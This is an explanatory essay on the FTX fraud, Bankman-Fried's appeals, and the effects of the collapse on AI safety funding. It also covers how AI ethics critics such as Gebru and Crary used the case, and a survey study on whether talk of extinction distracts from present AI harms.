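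FTX's own software let Alameda take more. An exchange that lets people trade with borrowed money normally closes out a losing account before its balance falls below zero, so that one customer's losses aren't covered with another's deposits. Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried built "special privileges" for Alameda into the code, which let it keep withdrawing when its balance was negative. That money came out of other customers' deposits. Alameda's credit limit was $65 billion, but its net worth was only somewhat more than $40 billion in late 2021, near the top of the market, so the limit didn't restrain it much.

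Alameda and Bankman-Fried spent the deposits on investments, political contributions, property and what Parker calls a lavish lifestyle. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that he often complained to Bankman-Fried about the large sums spent on real estate and endorsement deals with celebrities and stadiums. Singh also admitted signing blank cheques, which helped hide that political donations in his name came from customers' money.

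In the spring of 2022 cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. By June Alameda's net worth was down to around $10 billion, and its lenders began asking for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who was then running Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' funds. She also said he had her send one lender a false balance sheet to make Alameda look richer than it was. She had drawn up seven versions for him to choose from.

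When Alameda used customer deposits to repay its lenders in June, it shifted its likely losses onto customers who didn't know the risk existed. The lenders had agreed to lend to a cryptocurrency hedge fund and knew that hedge funds sometimes fail.

### The run of November 2022

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. A large part of Alameda's assets were FTT, a token that FTX had created and whose price depended on confidence in FTX. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the token's price fell, reducing the value of the assets Alameda would have needed to sell to pay them.

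Bankman-Fried tweeted on 7 November that "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." Wang testified that neither statement was true, because FTX did not have enough to cover withdrawals. FTX stopped paying customers on 8 November. Binance agreed to buy the company but backed out within about a day, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

That week Ellison told Alameda's staff that the firm had been repaying its loans with FTX customers' money, and one of them secretly recorded the meeting. When asked who had made that decision, she said Sam had. Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him to come up with legal justifications for the missing funds. Sun could think of some theoretical ones, but he warned that the facts didn't support them. He said Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all".

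Bankman-Fried has long described the collapse as a temporary shortage of cash at a business that had enough assets. That would be a reasonable explanation if FTX were a bank, because banks openly lend out deposits, and even a sound one can run short if everybody wants their money on the same day. But FTX had told its customers that it didn't lend out their deposits. An exchange that only holds deposits can survive a run of almost any size, since it just has to hand them back.

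His testimony shows how little protection the customers had. He told the jury that he posted the tweet because Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by roughly $10 billion, even after counting the $8 billion it owed FTX. He said he deleted it after learning that the market had crashed and the surplus was "only a little bit above" zero. Even if this is true, the safety of customers' savings depended on the price of a hedge fund's cryptocurrency, and nearly all of the $10 billion surplus had disappeared almost at once.

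### Losses and repayments

At the sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). He sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion, roughly the sum of those losses.

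Many classes of FTX customers have since recovered the full value of their claims, though only as it stood in November 2022, according to Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise sua* (2026). The people running the bankrupt company, usually called the estate, raised the money by recovering cash and cryptocurrency and selling FTX's investments. The repayment plan, which a bankruptcy judge approved in October 2024, promised most customers about 118% of the November 2022 value, with the extra as interest.

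The estate valued customers' holdings at November 2022 prices, when the market was close to its bottom. It priced a bitcoin at about $16,900, and a customer who had held one could expect around $20,000. By the time the judge approved the plan, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000. The customer would get back everything FTX owed in dollars, but this would buy only about a third of a bitcoin. Someone who had kept dollars on the exchange did much better, and lost mainly the use of the money for two years or more.

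Kaplan refused to give Bankman-Fried any credit for the recoveries, comparing him to a thief who bets his loot successfully in Las Vegas and then expects a shorter sentence because he can repay what he stole. The comparison fits the investments especially well. Customers would have borne the loss if every investment had failed, but nobody had offered them a share of the winnings. When some investments succeeded, customers received what FTX already owed them plus interest, and only because the company had gone bankrupt first. Bankman-Fried's public case for gambling had been about a donor's own money.

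### The money that went to AI safety

Bankman-Fried's largest single payment connected with AI safety was his investment of about $500 million in Anthropic in the spring of 2022, for a stake of about 8%. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company the year before to build advanced AI with an emphasis on safety. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in two parts, roughly two-thirds for $884 million and the rest for about $450 million.

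The estate therefore received more than $1.3 billion, over two and a half times what Bankman-Fried had paid. Molly White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, says that the Anthropic stake in particular helped substantially to repay customers. That's fair, but $1.3 billion is only about a sixth of the $8 billion that Kaplan said customers had lost, so the estate also needed many other assets, including cryptocurrencies whose prices had recovered.

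His giving was smaller but reached far more people. The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022. Beckstead ran it and MacAskill advised. The team hoped to give at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in the first year to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other longtermist projects. It reported committing about $132 million to more than 250 grants and investments by the end of June. By September the total was around $160 million.

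Beckstead, MacAskill and the three other members of the Future Fund team resigned together on 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy. They wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business that funded them, and that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Some recipients had already made plans around the money. Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost their grants to apply to it for funding.

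Organisations that had already received their money might have to give it back. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate can often recover gifts that the company made in the previous two years while it was insolvent. This applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong, because the company got nothing of comparable value in exchange and the gift left less for the people it owed. A charity that had spent a grant as promised could therefore have to find the same sum again.

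Within weeks of the collapse, the Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety organisation that Christiano had founded, said it would return a $1.25 million grant without waiting for a demand. It said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the legal position. In 2023 the estate sought information from another research group, the Center for AI Safety, about the $6.5 million that the group had received in 2022. At the end of 2023 Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million. The charities said this was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

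Bankman-Fried had said that he wouldn't "negatively fund" anybody, but in practice he did this to any organisation that had to repay his money after spending it.

### Repayment as a defence

Bankman-Fried's legal efforts since the trial have relied heavily on the claim that FTX always had enough to repay its customers. Before the trial, Kaplan barred him from arguing that he had intended to return the money, and later excluded evidence about the later value of FTX's investments. On appeal, his lawyers said that these rulings had kept the jury from hearing the full story, while prosecutors were free to suggest that the money was permanently lost.

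Parker and two other judges rejected the argument on 12 June 2026. They relied on *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that a person who uses a material lie to get someone to hand over money under a contract commits fraud, even if he doesn't mean to leave them poorer. Bankman-Fried's customers were therefore victims as soon as their deposits went to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money." Kaplan had similarly told the jurors that if Bankman-Fried set out to deceive people and deprive them of money even temporarily, "no amount of honest belief" that they would eventually benefit could excuse him.

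This rule would also defeat a more idealistic defence than the one Bankman-Fried offered. Someone who lies to get deposits commits fraud even if he does it because he has calculated that everyone, including the depositors, will probably be better off. Bankman-Fried denied stealing, and his lawyers told the jury that he had acted in good faith, not that he had stolen for the greater good.

In February 2026, while his appeal was pending, Bankman-Fried filed a motion for a new trial without consulting his lawyers. It named three witnesses whose evidence he described as newly discovered. Prosecutors called the motion a "transparent attempt" to spread false claims that FTX was solvent and that he was a victim of political retribution, according to the case summary in Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*. After two extensions of his deadline, he asked to withdraw the motion because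 he didn't expect a fair hearing from Kaplan. Kaplan refused the withdrawal and denied the motion in late April. CoinGeek's *Judge rejects new trial for FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that Kaplan thought the motion looked like part of "a plan to rescue his reputation" that Bankman-Fried had written down between the bankruptcy and his indictment.

He has also been trying to win a pardon from the president. He told Fox Business that he "absolutely" wanted one, as Kristen Altus (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried says he 'absolutely' wants a presidential pardon*, and he applied in the week of the appeal ruling. White noted that the pardon he requested would take effect after he completes his sentence, so it would restore rights such as voting but wouldn't get him out of prison. He seems unlikely to get any kind of pardon. Donald Trump had already publicly declined to pardon him, according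 to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. In July the Senate unanimously passed a resolution against clemency, which Keely (2026) covered in *Senate Unanimously Opposes SBF's Quest For Clemency*.

On 10 September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. His petition returns to repayment, claiming that there were "always more than enough assets available to repay customers" (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). He wants the justices to decide when, if ever, a court may hear evidence about victims' losses in a fraud case where the prosecution doesn't have to prove any loss. His argument that jurors heard about large losses from the prosecution but could not hear about repayment from him is stronger than his claim about assets.

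Bankman-Fried also argues that the $11 billion forfeiture is a "crushing fine" and therefore unconstitutional, as Varona (2026) reported in *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The appeals judges hinted at the November 2025 hearing that they found the sum too large, but they upheld it in June. The government's response is due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). The Supreme Court rejects nearly all such petitions. If it rejects this one and he is not pardoned, he will be eligible for release in 2044.

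### Did his reasoning drive the fraud?

The jury didn't have to decide what motivated Bankman-Fried. Prosecutors had to prove that he knowingly deceived people to get their money, but not why he wanted it. The trial still produced the most direct evidence available on his motives, mainly from Ellison.

Ellison had known Bankman-Fried since they both worked at Jane Street, and the two had dated on and off. She testified in October 2023 that he said he was willing to take large coin flips, such as one that would lose him $10 million on tails and win him slightly more on heads. She said he would also be happy to flip a coin if tails destroyed the world, as long as heads made it more than twice as good.

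Ellison also said Bankman-Fried had told her that he was a utilitarian and that attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing within utilitarianism didn't work. The only rule that mattered to him was to do whatever would produce the most utility. She said that working under him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal", and gave the false balance sheets and taking customers' money as examples.

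Ellison had reasons to say this, because she had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, and it helped her if the court saw Bankman-Fried as the source of her misconduct. She eventually received two years. There is little reason to doubt her account of the coin flip, because he had accepted much the same gamble on Cowen's podcast months before the collapse. Her account of his views on lying and stealing has much less public support, but it matters more, because a person can be risk-neutral about money and still think that stealing is off limits. Her testimony is the main evidence that Bankman-Fried had given up that limit as a matter of principle.

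She said that in the autumn of 2021 he was considering putting another $3 billion into venture investments and asked her to work out what would happen to Alameda if markets fell. She concluded that if the lenders called in their loans, Alameda would struggle to repay them without using FTX customers' money. He went ahead with the investments. By the following June the market had fallen, the lenders wanted their money back, and Alameda used customers' money to repay them. This is about as close as the record comes to showing a risk-neutral gambler, though a founder who was merely greedy or sure of his luck might have done the same.

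At the sentencing, Kaplan recalled the coin flip from Ellison's account and treated it as a reason to fear that Bankman-Fried would do something very bad again if he had the chance. He said that Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong but had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*). In Kaplan's view, Bankman-Fried had weighed the gains from getting away with it against the consequences of getting caught, multiplied by the odds.

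Kaplan described a man who bet on not getting caught. Critics of effective altruism can quote this, but it is limited evidence of why he made the bet. Kaplan did not have to find that the man was trying to benefit humanity, and the economist Gary Becker used the same calculation in 1968 to model criminals in general, whatever their motives.

A few days after FTX's bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged private Twitter messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who was herself an effective altruist, and she published them. She asked whether the ethics stuff was "mostly a front". He said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it, but it was a lot. He also described what he called a dumb game in which Westerners say the right things so that everyone likes them. Many readers took this as a confession that he had never believed in effective altruism, in which case its ideas could hardly have led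 him into fraud.

The messages allow another reading. Piper had interviewed Bankman-Fried that summer and asked whether people should do unethical things for the greater good, and he had said no. When she reminded him of that answer in the messages, he said it wasn't really true. If the front was his public respect for ordinary moral rules, a strict maximiser would have had good reason to put one up, and the messages are close to what Ellison told the jury eleven months later. At the end of November 2022, Bankman-Fried instead said in an interview that he had meant the things companies do to look good, not the causes he gave to.

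None of these statements deserves much weight on its own, whether Bankman-Fried was defending his motives or disparaging them. He wrote to Piper when his company had just failed, and Kaplan later found that he had repeatedly committed perjury at his trial.

At the trial, Bankman-Fried denied that there had been any fraud. He admitted to "a number of small mistakes and a number of larger mistakes", and said the biggest was that FTX had no risk management team. He claimed that he first learned of Alameda's $8 billion debt to FTX in October 2022 and was surprised by it. FTX's controls were indeed dreadful. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy and had earlier cleaned up after Enron, wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". This helps explain why nobody stopped the fraud, but not why Alameda sent out false balance sheets or why, as Singh testified,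 Bankman-Fried had him backdate and falsify FTX's revenue figures. Singh also said that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to hear that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX.

Greed explains the spending on property and celebrities more simply than philosophy does. Fame and political influence might have helped Bankman-Fried do more good later, but someone who is maximising the good can give that excuse for almost any expense, which makes the philosophical explanation hard to test.

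Overconfidence probably played a large part too. Bankman-Fried's forecasts to 80,000 Hours had allowed little chance of failure, and he told the jury he had believed that Alameda could repay what it owed. Someone can be both risk-neutral and badly wrong about the odds, but to the extent that he thought he was safe, he wasn't knowingly accepting a large chance of ruin for a larger gain.

Do Kwon and Alex Mashinsky, whose cryptocurrency businesses also failed in 2022, both later pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither had any known interest in effective altruism. Thousands of effective altruists had absorbed ideas about expected value similar to Bankman-Fried's without stealing anything. Such ideas are not needed for a cryptocurrency fraud, and they very seldom lead to one. They could still have made the FTX fraud larger, or made it easier for Bankman-Fried and his colleagues to feel justified,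 and one case isn't enough to show whether he would have behaved better without them.

There is good evidence that Bankman-Fried sincerely held risk-neutral views and ran Alameda in keeping with them. Those views plausibly also led him to take customers' deposits, but the evidence for this is largely Ellison's testimony. There is hardly any evidence that he sacrificed his customers to benefit people in the far future. Some of FTX's money did go to longtermist projects, and he spent part of his political budget promoting pandemic prevention. But in June 2022, when he had to choose who would bear Alameda's losses, he used customers' money to repay its lenders.

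## How AI ethics critics used the collapse, 2022–2025

On 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, WIRED published Timnit Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. Gebru, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google. She argued that effective altruists' money had steered AI research in ways that harm marginalised people.

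Similar complaints had been growing for some time before FTX collapsed. In October 2022, Zaitchik's *Billionaires' Big Plans for Humanity's Long-Term Future* and MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* both criticised effective altruism's interest in the far future. After the collapse, critics could connect this complaint to a widely known scandal.

### Gebru's essay

Gebru begins with effective altruists' conclusion that the most pressing problem in the world is stopping a future AI from exterminating humanity. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote, and billionaires who shared the effective altruists' view, including Bankman-Fried, paid for institutes, companies and university groups. In her account, they thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most tasks, was probably inevitable, so they aimed to make it beneficial.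 OpenAI began in 2015 with that aim and $1 billion in pledges. Five years later it released GPT-3, and other companies raced to build larger language models, which produced hateful text and disinformation.

Very little of Gebru's essay depends on FTX. She mentions the scandal near the start, lists Bankman-Fried among the funders and cites two things he helped fund. One was Anthropic, where his $500 million would be about 70% of the $704 million the company had raised. The other was a workshop on AI safety at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which advertised the Future Fund as its sponsor and offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. She doesn't mention FTX's customers or how Bankman-Fried reasoned about risk. She could have published nearly the same essay if he had been honest, and it would have been more alarming because he would still have had the money.

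Gebru's best evidence is the Anthropic investment, because there someone spent money in the name of safety on a company that builds large language models. Her account of OpenAI is weaker. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel had spoken at effective altruist conferences, but that doesn't show that the movement's ideas motivated their pledges, and Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 for commercial reasons. Meta paid for Galactica, a science model whose public demo it took down after three days. Gebru also writes that start-ups such as Stability AI had called OpenAI's limits on sharing realistic faces "paternalistic", which suggests that AI safety advocates had little influence over those start-ups. Effective altruists plausibly sped up the race, but Gebru doesn't show that the industry would have built smaller or better-documented models without them.

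Someone reposted the WIRED essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and proposed a database of misinformation about the movement. One commenter thought this a waste of time, because careful readers wouldn't fall for "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". Another thought Gebru was wrong to say that financial interests had captured AI safety research, but right about harms such as the carbon footprint of training and the exploitation of people who prepare the data. This commenter suggested that working on those problems would be the best way to prove her wrong. Nobody in the thread mentioned the investment in Anthropic, the fact they most needed to address, though a handful of comments can't show what effective altruists in general thought.

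### Permission to harm

Gebru and the critics who followed her argued that basing decisions on calculations about the far future permits people to harm others, draws money and attention away from people who are suffering now, and lets rich donors decide whose interests count. These claims are independent, and the FTX case supports some of them much more than others.

The claim about permission needs three premises:

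- The right action is whichever has the best expected outcome, counting future people.
- There may be so many future people that a tiny improvement in their prospects outweighs a grave harm to people alive today.
- No moral rule forbids the harm.

Anyone who accepts all three has to accept, in principle, robbing or even killing particular people in order to make extinction slightly less likely.

The philosopher Alice Crary, who had attacked effective altruism in 2021, criticized its longtermist branch in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She wrote that longtermist reasoning would make reducing the risk of extinction seem important enough to "justify almost any means", including steps that led to the deaths of millions. She granted that some longtermists oppose such steps, but said that even they offer "frighteningly few safeguards" to keep their calculations from resembling a dictator's.

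Greaves and MacAskill reject the third premise because they accept side constraints, and in theory that is enough to block the conclusion. Crary's remark about safeguards raises the further question of whether people who believe the first two premises will keep respecting a constraint when doing so means giving up a large expected benefit. The answer depends on how people behave, so a case like FTX can count as evidence.

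The collapse gave critics an example that Torres's 2021 essays had lacked, in which a man publicly committed to maximising expected value had harmed identifiable people, his customers. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried rejected rules against lying and stealing, which matches the third premise almost exactly. But she testified in October 2023, so critics writing in the first months after the collapse could only guess at how he had justified himself.

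The second premise, about future people, fits the case badly. Bankman-Fried used deposits to repay Alameda's lenders and buy property, and a thief can use the same reasoning on behalf of people alive today. At about $4,000 a life, someone who steals $4,000 and spends it on bednets can claim to have saved one person. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the future population, spending the same money on AI safety would save 4,000 people. Longtermism makes the thief's excuse much stronger, but anyone who maximises expected value without constraints can use it.

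David Z. Morris, a writer who has followed the case closely, blamed maximising itself. His *What is TESCREALism?* credits the investor Nic Carter with helping him to see this. Carter had condemned effective altruism as an outgrowth of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. Morris traces the whole problem to breaking the Kantian and Christian rule against treating human beings as instruments. This describes well what happened to the deposits. Customers had agreed to let FTX hold their money, and Bankman-Fried used those customers as a source of capital without asking them.

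Crary called the fraud "a sideshow to the main event" because she thinks longtermism would be just as corrupt if all its followers obeyed the law. Effective altruists could answer critics who relied on the fraud by condemning fraud, as MacAskill had done within days of the bankruptcy, but that didn't answer Crary's argument.

### Donors who decide for everyone

According to the argument about rich donors, a few of them pay for most of the work on a question that affects everybody, and the people who do that work adjust their priorities or keep quiet to keep the money. The people affected can't overrule either group. If this is true, the arrangement is objectionable even when the donors choose well, whether they care about malaria or the distant future, and whether or not they made their money honestly.

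Timothy Noah made a similar argument in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic in November 2022. He thought the movement's most distinctive skill was avoiding subjects that might offend billionaires. Searching the Effective Altruism Forum, he found five posts on economic inequality, 39 on blockchain technology and 205 on the welfare of wild animals. He also quoted Cremer's complaint, made to The New Yorker that August, that everyone now had to listen to three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried "because he's the one with all the money."

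Noah's count is weaker evidence than Cremer's complaint, because effective altruists had spent years moving money from rich countries to poor ones, which addresses inequality even if posts about it aren't labelled that way. Noah also admitted that other philanthropists avoid the subject. The leader of a liberal think tank had once told him that rich donors on the left are no more willing than those on the right to fund research into reviving the labour movement.

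Another writer in The New Republic went much further that month. MacAskill had said that if Bankman-Fried misused customers' funds, he had betrayed the movement's principles. The writer replied that nobody can make a billion dollars without harming people, so MacAskill was objecting to theft while accepting low wages and union busting as normal. The writer summed up the movement's outlook as "Rich makes right". The FTX case can't support an argument that broad, because customers lost their deposits through the breaking of a specific promise. A critic of capitalism needs other evidence to show that billionaires who keep their promises do comparable harm.

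Crary's version is narrower and easier to support. She argues that wealthy people who give through tax-exempt charities direct money that would partly have gone to taxes, where voters would have had some say over it. She also listed commitments that the Future Fund made while MacAskill was advising it, including $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he had co-founded, $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised, and about $7 million for fellowships, prizes and similar projects at these and other organisations he was affiliated with. These came to about $36 million of the roughly $160 million the fund had committed by September 2022, and they were a conflict of interest even if nobody acted dishonestly.

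The facts about FTX support this argument better than either of the others. Perhaps a third of the money committed to effective altruism was Bankman-Fried's, and a team of five chose the Future Fund's grants. Before that fund existed, Cremer and Kemp had already encountered colleagues who were afraid of offending funders. When FTX failed, organisations that had never dealt in cryptocurrency lost their budgets in the same week. All of this would have been just as worrying if Bankman-Fried had never misused customers' deposits.

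However, these facts show only that donors had the power to set priorities, which doesn't mean they chose worse ones than somebody else would have. The facts are also true of philanthropy in general. DAIR itself has relied on the Ford and MacArthur foundations, whose trustees are also unelected. Crary is consistent about this, since she draws on an older literature about the political influence of the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations. Politicians on the American right made their own version of the complaint in 2026.

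### Money and attention for present harms

Critics most often argued that worrying about the far future diverts resources from people who are suffering now. This criticism holds only if money, research time or political attention is limited, and if concern about extinction draws on that limited supply rather than on, say, money that donors would have spent on themselves. It also requires that the people suffering now have a stronger claim to those resources.

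Expected-value reasoning can rank an enormous harm such as climate change below other problems. In November 2022 The New Republic pointed out that 80,000 Hours ranked climate change seventh among the world's most pressing problems. The charity put the chance that climate change would directly cause extinction at about 1 in a million, and guessed that its contribution to other existential risks was at most about 1 in 10,000. It said that 13 degrees of warming would be an unprecedented humanitarian disaster, but that people could very likely adapt well enough to avoid extinction.

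The low ranking makes sense only if the future is very large. Suppose there will be 10¹⁴ future people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction then costs

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10¹⁰

lives in expectation. A disaster that is certain to kill a billion people, but spares the species, costs 10⁹, which is a tenth as much. Crary was appalled by reasoning of this kind in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where his best guess was that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming.

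Crary also returned to the passage in Beckstead's thesis about saving lives in rich and poor countries. Beckstead had since added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that giving priority to people who are worse off is generally best for public health. Crary replied that he hadn't disavowed the reasoning behind the passage. That reasoning matters here because Beckstead went on to choose the Future Fund's grants.

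The losses of FTX's customers are no evidence of diversion, because Bankman-Fried took their money rather than overlooking their needs in favor of the distant future. The relevant evidence is how the Future Fund spent its $160 million, and this counts as diversion only if the money would otherwise have helped people in need. Any of it that came from customer deposits would otherwise have stayed with the depositors. Judging by Bankman-Fried's other spending, some of the rest might have gone on property and celebrity endorsements.

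Within five months of the collapse, critics were making the argument without mentioning FTX. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced the letter's question of whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them. The letter also cited the Stochastic Parrots paper.

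Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", answered the AI pause letter on 31 March in a statement on DAIR's website (2023). They wrote that the letter's hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" and that it addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes the information people rely on, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate.

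The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted a way to tell synthetic media from real media, and both said unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. The same authors had warned against ever larger models in 2021, and a pause would have temporarily stopped companies from training them. But it would have done little for an artist whose work a company had already used, or for a worker with post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output, because the existing products would have stayed on sale.

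Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities and a story about AI that benefit the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

By the summer of 2023, the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction had become common. The journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a philosophical paper, *Big bang, low bar*, later responded to it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. Most people who asserted or denied that such talk is a distraction offered no data.

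### Testing whether extinction talk distracts people

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one form of the claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited participants through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

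Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read about immediate risks, one read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

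People who read headlines about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing such threats, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted these readers from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
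|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
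| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the only clear change is an increase in concern about immediate harms. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the distraction hypothesis, and its p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the third experiment, which had a larger sample, showed no such drop.

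Reading a few headlines about extinction evidently didn't make people disregard bias or misinformation. Participants in all three groups and the control group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The experiments are good evidence of how the public responds to news stories, but critics such as Gebru were mainly worried about funders, researchers and legislators. A participant can give every harm a high rating, but a foundation that gives $1 million to one group can't give the same money to another. The experiments also tested a single exposure to five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The paper's title therefore claims more than the experiments can show. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement,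 saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Some advocates of AI safety ignored the difference. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, is fairer. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

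The scattered evidence on institutions doesn't suggest that support for work on present harms collapsed. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction drew heavy press coverage, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic misuse. By contrast, the British government's AI summit that autumn concentrated on extreme risks.

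This evidence suggests that the money came from largely separate donors, but we can't tell from it how much the same institutions would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. Ford was not choosing between DAIR and the kind of research that Bankman-Fried funded, so when the Future Fund closed, AI ethics groups had no reason to expect its money. Competition for researchers and for legislators' time is more plausible than competition for funding, but much harder to measure.

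### TESCREAL and the books of 2025

Gebru and Torres next turned from funding to the history of the ideas. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they coined the term TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope to transform humanity through technology, and rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the pair said they needed an acronym because connecting each person separately to all of these ideologies had become unmanageable. Gebru said that her own interest was mainly in eugenics.

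Gebru and Torres argue in their paper that the push to build AGI descends from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism, and that its leaders have inherited discriminatory attitudes. Jaiswal (2025) summarises the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres quote leading figures on race and intelligence, and they argue that companies can call themselves AI safety organisations while releasing unsafe products and escaping responsibility for them. They list Bankman-Fried among eight current and former billionaires who subscribe to such ideologies or share the vision behind them. They treat him as a funder, and their argument would hardly change without him.

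That list also shows what is wrong with the label. It groups Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, who paid for research on the dangers of AI, with Marc Andreessen, an investor who campaigns against restricting it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's answer, that effective altruists and the accelerationists who want to build AI as fast as possible have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". That may be true, but a legislator deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know where they differ. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Knowing that the label applies to people gives us some idea of who they knew and what they had read, but doesn't help us predict which of them will want to slow AI down or which will steal.

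An idea's origins also can't settle whether it is true. Gebru and Torres make a better argument from engineering in the same paper. Engineers test a system against its intended uses, and if a company says its system can do anything, nobody can draw up a complete set of tests or say when the system has failed one. They conclude that developers should build systems with well-defined purposes. People who have never heard of transhumanism can accept this conclusion, as can people who fear extinction.

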